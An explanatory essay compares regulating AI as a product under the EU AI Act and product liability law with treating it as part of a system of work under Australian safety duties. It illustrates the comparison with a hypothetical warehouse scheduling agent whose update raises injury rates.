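# Regulating AI as a system of work rather than as a product

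## Two approaches to making AI safe

A government that wants to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe can regulate it as a product or as part of a system of work. Under the product approach, the company that develops an AI system must show that it meets safety requirements before selling it. After the sale, the company faces monitoring, recall orders and lawsuits if the system proves defective. The European Union took this approach in its AI Act of 2024. The other approach treats an AI system as part of how an organisation works, alongside its machinery, rosters and supervisors, and requires the organisation to keep the work safe for as long as it continues. Occupational safety law has long relied on duties of this kind, and in February 2026 the parliament of the Australian state of New South Wales expressly extended them to AI. A third approach combines elements of both and places safety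 duties on AI developers as firms.

The choice between regulating a product and regulating a system of work matters much more for software that changes every month and makes decisions about people's work than it does for a toaster. It makes little difference for a toaster because a toaster stays the same after it leaves the factory.

### A warehouse and its software

Suppose a company runs a warehouse where 150 people pick and pack goods for delivery. It buys an AI agent from a software supplier. The agent assigns shifts, sets the picking rate (how many items each worker should collect in an hour) and reorders stock. Every month the supplier replaces the model with a new version. For a year the warehouse records about two injuries a month, mostly strained backs and shoulders. After the June update, it records four a month through August.

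More people get hurt under the June version, but nobody can find a fault in it. Each function does what its designers intended. It forecasts demand better than its predecessor, so it orders stock in fewer, larger deliveries, which happen to arrive in the afternoon, when the aisles are fullest. It gives more shifts to the fastest pickers, as the company asked. Like every earlier version, it calculates the picking rate from the recent speed of whoever is on shift. Because those people are now mostly fast, the rate climbs, and their slower colleagues hurry to keep up in crowded aisles.

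A product regulator would start with the agent. It would ask who put the agent on the market and for what intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states for it. It would then check whether the agent met the legal requirements for that use when it was sold, and whether the instructions warned customers about fast picking rates. The regulator would also have to decide whether the June version is still the same product. Under the AI Act, that depends on whether the update is a "substantial modification". The text that Digital Policy Alert reproduces defines this as a change after release that the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The supplier announced monthly updates from the beginning and the purpose hasn't changed, so it has a reasonable argument that the June version needs no new assessment.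 But if the regulator finds a breach, an order against the supplier can protect workers in every warehouse that uses the agent.

A workplace inspector would start on the warehouse floor and check whether the company is doing this work safely now. Safe Work Australia, the national body that develops Australia's model work safety laws, describes four steps for a business that uses AI: identify the hazards, assess the risks, control them, then monitor and review the controls. The business must review its controls before any change likely to bring risks they may not handle, and the guidance gives a software update as an example. This applies even if the business didn't request the update, and Safe Work Australia specifically notes that updates "pushed" by software providers can introduce or change risks.

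So the inspector can ask what the manager did before the June version went live, including whether anyone found out what would change or talked to the pickers. The inspector can also ask whether a picker can slow down without a penalty and whether a supervisor has the authority to overrule the agent. These are ordinary concerns in the field. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) lists both algorithms that pressure people to work faster and workers with limited power to override a system's decisions. The inspector can ask all this without showing that the software is defective. The manager may truthfully reply that the supplier never explained what the update would do.

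### Regulation, compensation and the duty to run work safely

Product safety regulation governs what a business may put on the market and what it must do about the product afterwards. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the European version, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. The law sets "essential requirements" for a type of product. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, in which the provider itself or an outside body checks that the product meets those requirements. The provider may then apply the CE label and sell the product across the EU, where national market surveillance authorities watch for problems.

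The product approach takes some account of what happens after a sale, because whether a product is safe depends on how it is used. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer goods, so it would not cover the warehouse agent, but it states the idea clearly. It defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" (EUR-Lex, 2026). Those conditions include how long people actually use the product.

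Product liability is a separate body of law that lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker. A regulator can order a recall before anyone gets hurt, but a picker with a torn shoulder receives nothing from a recall or from a fine on the supplier, and has to bring a claim. Kaminski and Selbst describe liability as a backstop to regulation and a way for individuals to get redress. Product regulation and liability both belong to the product approach because both concern the condition of a thing that somebody sold. Work safety law has a similar division. An inspector can order changes or start a prosecution, while an injured picker normally gets money through workers' compensation insurance.

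A process duty is a continuing legal duty on whoever runs an activity to run it safely, whatever equipment they use. In Australia the main duty holder is the "person conducting a business or undertaking", or PCBU, which in the example is the warehouse company. The company must do what is "reasonably practicable", which broadly means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. It does not have to guarantee that nobody ever strains a back. Buying a well-tested agent does not discharge the duty, because the duty concerns the work, which continues after the purchase.

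Lawyers use "system of work" to mean the way an employer organises people, equipment, instructions, supervision, and the pace and sequence of work. In the warehouse, it includes the agent and its picking rate, the width of the aisles, the afternoon deliveries, and whether the supervisor feels able to intervene. According to the legal journal LSJ, the New South Wales law requires businesses to assess and control digital systems as a system of work.

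### Adaptive systems, agentic systems and emergent hazards

Three properties make the warehouse case hard, and they can occur separately.

An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after release. The legal definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, allows for this with the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Even a model that does not learn from new data in use behaves differently if the supplier replaces it with a new version or the customer moves it to a building with narrower aisles. The warehouse agent is adaptive mainly because of its updates.

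An agentic system pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, often with software tools and sometimes alongside other agents. A program that only suggested a roster for a manager to approve would not be agentic. The warehouse agent publishes the roster and orders stock itself, so its decisions about deliveries can change people's working conditions before any manager has seen those decisions.

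An emergent hazard arises from how a system interacts with people, tools or other systems, rather than from any single part. A good enough inspection of a ladder would reveal a hidden defect such as a hairline crack, but an engineer could study the June version for weeks and find nothing wrong. In a warehouse with wider aisles and morning deliveries, the same version might hurt nobody. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI regulation on this ground, arguing that it treats risk as an attribute of the system and the technology as otherwise stable.

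The criticism goes a little far as a description of product law in general. Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*, a copy of the EU's consumer safety rules, lists a product's effect on other products among the things to consider, where their use together is reasonably foreseeable. Product law does not easily cover a combination that nobody could reasonably foresee at the time of assessment, or that exists at only one site. A business on the site is better placed to notice it, and Safe Work Australia tells businesses to consider how different hazards "could interact and combine".

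### Means, outcomes and management

Regulators decide whether a duty applies to a product or to an activity, and they separately decide how to write the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes.

Technology-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer call it, specifies the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. For example, a rule might require a height-adjustable packing table for every picker. Performance-based regulation sets an outcome, such as a cap on the total weight a picker may lift in an hour, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this idea to Hammurabi's Code. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, when the firm is planning. It requires the firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and, in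 most versions, show that it follows the plan.

An American rule on chemical plants shows how much this last kind can require. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule that makes firms analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process and write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies. Firms must update those procedures when the process or the technology changes, certify them every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. An inspector would want to see something close to this for the work-allocation software in the warehouse.

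Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of regulation depends on how alike the regulated firms are and how easily the government can measure results. Rules that prescribe means work where firms have similar operations and stable technology, because one good solution then fits nearly all of them. Rules that set outcomes work where the regulator can measure those outcomes. The case for management-based rules is strongest where results are hard to measure and either firms differ or their technology keeps changing, since a firm knows far more about its own operations than the regulator does. The argument is theoretical and assumes all other things are equal. It also depends on whether the regulator can make firms take these rules seriously. Massachusetts, for instance, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing that use, but does not require them to carry the plans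 out.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI and conclude that regulators should rely mainly on management-based rules. AI tools are too varied, and change too fast, for a regulator to specify designs in advance, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for any one set of performance tests to cover. They make an exception for narrow tools such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can be given the same test as any other brakes.

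The warehouse falls somewhere in between, because injuries can be counted, but the count arrives late and is noisy. If injuries occur independently at an average of two a month, chance alone will produce four or more in about one month in seven. At the end of June, the manager could not have told a dangerous update from a month of bad luck. By the time the August figures showed which it was, the supplier had replaced the model twice more. An outcome rule could punish the company for its injury record, but it would have given the manager little help in June.

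Product regulation relies heavily on the first two kinds of rule. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can make a product safer either by specifying its design features or by requiring it to pass safety tests. Process duties are closer to management-based rules. They start from what looks like an outcome, the health and safety of workers, but in practice a business meets them by repeatedly identifying, assessing, controlling and reviewing risks.

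These are tendencies, and each body of law contains a good deal of the other approach. The AI Act is a product law, but its Article 9, which Coglianese and Crum count as management-based, is a process rule. It requires risk management for high-risk systems as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. Work safety law also places duties on those who design, make, import or supply things for use at work. According to Safe Work Australia, designers of AI must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their products are without risks to health and safety, and must tell the businesses that use them about the hazards they identify.

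Both the supplier of the warehouse agent and a company that buys it could therefore owe duties of both kinds. The two approaches differ in who carries the main duty, which matters because the supplier and the company can examine different things. A supplier with 400 customers can test its agent against typical sites but will never learn how wide the aisles are in this particular warehouse. The company can measure its aisles in an afternoon but cannot find out for itself why the June model tends to choose large deliveries.

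## The EU AI Act and the case for checking AI before sale

From December 2027, the warehouse agent's supplier will have to assess the agent's risks, test it, document it and declare that it complies with the law before selling it in the European Union. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that firms needed were late. The Act sets out a detailed plan for checking AI before sale, but there is very little experience so far of carrying it out.

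### How the EU regulates goods

The AI Act's plan for checking AI before sale comes from the New Legislative Framework, common rules that the EU adopted in 2008 for selling goods across its member states. The framework's central idea dates from 1985, when the EU gave up trying to write the technical details of every product into legislation. Since then, legislators have stated what a product must achieve. For instance, a lift car must not fall freely if the power fails or a component breaks. Engineers on standards committees then work out how to build and test a lift that meets that requirement.

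A committee's document becomes a harmonised standard only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves it. The Commission describes the procedure in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. It asks one or more of three recognised standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Manufacturers may instead prove compliance in some other way, but without that presumption.

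The AI Act extends this arrangement to software. One of its recitals, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, ties the rules for high-risk AI to Regulation 765/2008, one of the laws that make up the framework. In its formal request for AI standards, the European Commission confirms that the presumption can cover Articles 9 to 15, which contain the Act's main technical requirements.

### Is the warehouse agent high-risk?

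Most AI software is exempt from those requirements because they apply only to high-risk systems. *Article 6*, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, sets out two routes into that class. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that controls a lift's brakes could qualify.

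The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. The employment entry includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or that monitor or evaluate their performance. The warehouse agent falls under this entry because it gives more shifts to the fastest pickers.

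The Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasoning, register the system and show the record to the authorities on request. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, so the agent would stay in the high-risk class.

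The result depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system sold only for ordering stock would not be on the list, even though the agent's large afternoon deliveries contributed to people getting hurt.

The 2026 amendments make purpose more important for AI in products too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. That exception concerns software that breaks, whereas the warehouse agent optimised performance and never malfunctioned.

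### What the supplier must do before selling

Article 9 requires a risk management system. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include some interactions with other AI systems. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

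The Act requires testing before the sale, against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. For example, the supplier might simulate a thousand shifts in warehouses of different shapes and require the agent to keep the picking rate below a safe limit in at least 999 of them. The Act doesn't specify the safe limit or the required number of shifts, so the supplier has to choose and defend both unless a standard has already set them.

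Article 10 requires the datasets for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the system, so data from spacious modern warehouses would be a poor basis for an agent also sold to cramped old ones. Providers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The warehouse agent has such a loop between the shifts it assigns and the picking rate it calculates. Whether the result is a "bias" in the legal sense is debatable, but a supplier that took the requirement seriously would probably find the loop.

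The supplier must record all this in technical documentation and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the agent goes on the market. The agent must be able to record events automatically, and the supplier must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Customers get instructions that state the agent's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous, and any changes the supplier had planned at the time of assessment. If the supplier knew that fast crews would push up the rate, it would have to warn the warehouse in these instructions.

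Article 14 makes human oversight partly a design requirement. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system need to be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They also need help to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The warehouse's supplier would have to provide some way to reject a roster or halt the agent. But the supplier cannot ensure that a supervisor with orders waiting feels free to use it. The Act places separate duties on deployers for how they operate the system.

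Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider states the accuracy figures in the instructions. Even with an accurate demand forecast, however, the warehouse agent would still send too much stock into the aisles at three in the afternoon.

The Act sets requirements for the supplier's organisation as well as for the agent. Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and incident reports, and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. The amended Act scales these elements to the supplier's size, but small firms must still provide the level of protection the law requires.

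### The assessment and what happens afterwards

Once it has the evidence, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 prescribes an internal assessment for employment systems and everything else in Annex III except biometrics, so no outside body checks the warehouse agent before sale. Biometric systems may need an independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, and AI in products generally follows the procedure required by existing product law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, reflects this division in its new list of specialisms for notified bodies, which covers product law and biometrics but not employment, credit or education. The list also has a technical code for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI".

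The supplier then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the agent in an EU database and applies the CE marking. After the sale, it must monitor how the agent performs and report serious incidents. If the supplier has reason to think the agent breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the agent. National market surveillance authorities can also investigate and order these measures. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the software, so a recall need not involve sending anything back.

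Like Article 9's continuing risk management, the Act's rules on quality management and monitoring resemble process duties. The quality management rules concern how a firm works rather than what it makes, and the monitoring rules require a provider to collect and review experience from use. The Act's wording is stricter than the usual process duty in one respect. It requires design measures as far as technically feasible, with no express allowance for cost at that step, whereas a PCBU has to do what is reasonably practicable.

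But all this risk management is still about the AI system. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The warehouse's aisles therefore matter as a foreseeable condition of use. The supplier can design for narrow aisles or warn about them, but it has no duty to find out whether this customer has moved its shelves.

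### The case for a check before sale

The best argument for this system is that one good check protects many people. Suppose a supplier spends 2,000 hours assessing its agent. If each of its 400 customers had to repeat the work, they would spend 800,000 hours in total, and most would do it badly because they cannot see the training data or alter the model. A requirement on the supplier also protects workers whose employers would never have done an assessment. Process duties protect those workers less well because they depend on each business taking its duty seriously.

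The supplier is also the right party to carry much of the burden. It knows how it trained the model and what each version changed, and it can fix a fault for every customer at once. A warehouse manager can refuse an update or slow the line, but cannot rewrite the function that sets the rate. In the June incident, the supplier might have noticed the climbing picking rate before anyone was injured if it had tested its agent with fast crews and busy aisles.

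A third advantage is that firms can know what the law requires before they invest in a product. Process duties are deliberately open-ended, so a business may learn that its precautions fell short only when an inspector or a court examines an injury. Harmonised standards are meant to be more definite. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the first standard for the Act, argues that such documents create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice. A published list of steps can be very useful to a start-up without a legal department.

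Finally, common requirements let a supplier that complies sell the same agent throughout the EU without redesigning it for 27 national systems. The Act limits member states' power to add their own requirements for AI, but Article 2 lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers' rights more strongly when employers use AI. A member state could therefore put a demanding process duty on the warehouse and still accept the supplier's CE marking.

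These arguments justify putting substantial duties on the supplier, but they are less convincing as a case for relying on the supplier's own check. An assessment that can protect 400 workplaces can also endanger them if it is done badly, and for employment systems the assessor is the company that wants to make the sale. Its reputation and the threat of inspections and fines give it reasons to be careful, but they are not a substitute for an independent examination. The argument from certainty has a more immediate problem because most of the standards are not yet available.

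### The missing standards and the 2026 delay

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. The committee's work for the AI Act covers subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight, and several of its subjects had little established practice to base a standard on.

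By late 2025 the committee was so far behind that its parent organisations changed the procedure. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are held for the next version of the standard. The organisations called the change exceptional and temporary, and kept the enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

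CEN-CENELEC published the first resulting standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. It supports Article 17, so it helps a supplier show that it has sound procedures for design, documentation and control throughout a system's life. In its July announcement, CEN-CENELEC described it as one of the first building blocks of a larger set covering risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

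The first standard, EN 18286, covers the management of the organisation that makes an AI system, which is odd for a product law. A standard for a lift can specify a load and a test, but a supplier could follow EN 18286 well without learning what picking rate is too fast. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based rules where results are hard to measure. Later standards may set more specific tests, but for now the Act gives more guidance on how a provider should organise its work than on how safe its product must be.

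The Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines in response to the shortage. According to its recitals, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text uses fixed dates instead. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), adds that the general application date remains 2 August 2026. The timetable is now as follows.

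| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's remaining provisions, except those with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including employment (originally 2 August 2026) |
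| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I, such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The new dates give some systems much more than an extra 16 months. Outside the public sector, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. According to the Omnibus recitals, the date of the first unit counts, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of its agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment. This spares firms from reassessing old products, but it may also give them a reason to avoid significant improvements. For the warehouse agent, much would depend on whether a monthly change of model counts as a significant design change.

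The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. If the warehouse installed a robot arm whose AI system stopped it from hitting people, the requirements would come through the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add AI rules to that regulation, with a consistent level of protection, that apply by 2 August 2028. Where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission can limit the overlapping requirements.

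Another amendment weakens the duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had enough of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This duty is one of the few in the Act that apply directly to ordinary businesses using AI, whatever the system's risk class.

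Enforcement became stronger in one area. The AI Office, part of the Commission, gained exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

Supporters of the product approach can fairly reply that standards for AI are new, while manufacturers of lifts and toys benefit from decades of work on theirs, and that a delay in writing standards does not make them a bad idea. But the delay does reveal a weakness in the approach. Firms could legally have complied without harmonised standards, yet legislators decided that making them try would cost too much. When technology moves quickly, a system that depends on agreed specifications will leave people without its protection for some time, and the specifications may need updating soon after they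 are agreed.

### Can a conformity assessment protect fundamental rights?

The Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but critics think the EU has borrowed from the wrong body of law to do this. Kaminski and Selbst object to treating AI systems as products, like lifts or toys, because they think many are better understood as bureaucratic processes. For example, if a city office uses software to flag benefit claims for investigation, whether it treats people fairly depends on how many claims it chooses to flag, whether it stops payments while it investigates, and whether a claimant can get a mistake corrected. A developer can test the software's error rate before sale, but the office makes most of these decisions.

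Measurement is also a problem. Engineers can agree on the load that a lift must carry, but they have no comparable way to settle how many more women than men a recruitment tool may wrongly reject. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that the Act extends product safety logic to areas such as human rights, where the usual conformity procedures may not work well. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit likewise find that the Act combines product safety and fundamental rights poorly. Article 9 requires a provider of recruitment software to judge whether the remaining risk to applicants' rights is acceptable, and the provider then assesses its own compliance.

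Standards could make that judgment less arbitrary, but they would move it to a committee. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within, and warn that this structure threatens the Act's substance and legitimacy. If JTC 21 decides how to test for discrimination, its unelected members settle part of a political question. The Commission's review gives elected governments only indirect influence over the answer. The decision to skip formal votes strengthens this objection, even though the enquiry stage remains.

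The critics' other complaint is about redress. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act, despite its concern for individual rights, gives people no individual right of redress, and that its institutions focus on products in the market rather than on hearing rights cases. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86 lets people affected by a high-risk system demand an explanation of certain decisions, but neither article provides compensation or reverses a decision.

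The EU's answer is that the AI Act was meant to work alongside other laws. Data protection law still applies, so a person can complain to an authority and go to court if dissatisfied. Equality law covers discrimination in hiring, and product liability law compensates some injuries. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a "safety net" for AI products that are not high-risk. The Act also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. That assessment covers the particular use, so it could include how the benefits office handles a flagged claim.

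This answers the complaint about redress better than the one about measurement. A rejected applicant may well have a remedy under equality law, but that law does not set an acceptable error rate for a software company to meet before anyone applies. Graux and colleagues find that relying on many laws also duplicates work, even though each law is well targeted. For example, an organisation may have to carry out both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. The Omnibus reduces this duplication by letting the first assessment refer to the second. However, it also directs equality bodies and other rights authorities to the market surveillance authority when they want a provider's documents under the Act, which adds a step before the bodies that hear complaints can get the evidence they need.

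### Systems without a single intended purpose

Product law works best when a product has a recognisable purpose, but a general-purpose AI model may draft letters, write software and plan rosters. Its developer cannot test every use, and testing only the advertised ones may miss important ones.

Suppose the warehouse company had told a general-purpose assistant to allocate shifts by each picker's speed, instead of buying a specialised agent. Under Article 25, a business that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The warehouse company could become responsible for the training data and technical documentation of a system it did not build. The original developer must normally help by supplying documents, known failure modes and access for testing. But the amended Article 25 releases the developer from that duty if it clearly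 specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms could therefore leave the whole burden with a company that knows very little about neural networks. This undermines the claim that the product approach puts responsibility on the party with technical knowledge.

The provider of a high-risk system and a developer that supplies it with a model must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this obligation subject to fines.

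The Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the EU added late in the negotiations. Its rules apply to developers however their customers use the models. Developers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Kaminski and Selbst note that these provisions depart from the product safety framework. The provisions partly solve the problem of purpose by regulating what the developer does rather than what the product is for.

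The ban on AI-generated intimate images, which has applied since 2 December 2026, takes a similar step for systems. A provider cannot avoid the ban just by stating an innocent purpose. A system may not go on the market if its design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

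## Liability for defective AI

A picker who wants the agent's supplier to pay for her torn shoulder has to rely on product liability law. The EU has had common rules on this since 1985 and has now rewritten them to account for software. The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

Both the old and new rules impose strict (no-fault) liability. The picker must show that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her, but she does not have to show that anyone at the supplier was careless.

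### An uneven start

The new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Because it is a directive, each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law to implement it. Those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where its text allows it.

The new product liability directive originally covered products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to apply only to products marketed before that day. Neither would have covered an agent launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing "9 December" to "8 December".

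Many EU states are behind schedule in writing the Product Liability Directive into national law. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament.

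An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a member state is late in transposing the new Directive, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. But the injured person might first have to argue about whether software is a product, a question the Directive is meant to settle.

### Who counts as the maker

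The Directive's definition of a product includes software. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book or bare source code. They also exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the defects.

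A business that puts its own brand on somebody else's agent is also a manufacturer, as is one that develops a product for its own use. The warehouse company would be the manufacturer if it had built the agent in-house. A company that simply buys an agent is not a manufacturer. In Januschewsky's view, for example, a tax adviser does not become one by drafting letters to clients with ChatGPT. A buyer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the product outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service.

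When the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative. This matters for AI because many suppliers are American or Chinese.

### What makes an AI system defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular worker or employer expected. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it.

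The supplier of the warehouse agent would probably first argue that the June version worked as designed. That isn't a complete defence, because the design itself may be defective. Fast crews and crowded aisles are normal in warehouses, and people can reasonably expect scheduling software not to keep raising the pace until somebody gets hurt. A warning about fast crews in the manual would not settle the matter, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

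Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A supplier whose agent learned to skip rest breaks could not avoid liability for resulting harm by arguing that no one had programmed it to do so.

Releasing a better version later does not by itself make the earlier one defective. If the supplier fixes the picking rate in September, the picker can use the change to help explain what was wrong in June, but she still has to make the rest of her case. The rule seems sensible, since suppliers might hesitate to improve their systems if they feared that every improvement would count as admitting a defect.

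### Control through updates

Product liability law used to focus on a product's condition when it left the factory. A manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, for instance because a garage had fitted the wrong brakes. The Directive keeps this defence except for defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company.

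So the warehouse supplier could not defend itself by proving that the version it originally sold was safe. The injured picker also avoids the argument over "substantial modification" that complicates the AI Act, because an ordinary monthly update is enough for liability if it makes the agent defective. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

A supplier can also be liable for failing to send an update that was necessary for safety and within its control to send. Yet according to the recitals, the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. A supplier may therefore stop supporting an old agent, but if it could still repair a dangerous fault and does not, it will probably have to pay for the resulting injuries. It avoids this liability if it sent the repair and the customer failed to install it.

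The "development risk" defence is the one most likely to matter for new AI. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is based on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse, and the relevant period continues while the manufacturer controls the product. The defence would give little help to the warehouse supplier, which could have found the rising rate by simulating a few weeks with fast crews. A developer would have a much better argument, even for equally serious injuries, if no known test could have revealed its model's dangerous behaviour.

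States may remove this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. The same accident with an AI agent could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### Proving the defect and its effects

The warehouse recorded 12 injuries from June to August, twice the six expected from past experience. If injuries occur independently at the old rate, 12 or more would occur by chance in about one three-month period in 50. The increase is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that the update injured any one picker. If the update doubled the number of injuries, half of the 12 people would have been hurt anyway, so on these figures alone the chance that it injured this picker is only 50%.

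To make a stronger case, an injured picker needs details such as the rate the agent set on the day she was hurt and what the supplier's tests had shown, and the supplier holds most of them. The Directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, which is more useful to a picker's lawyer than raw logs. According to the recitals, disclosure can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling the evidence it has.

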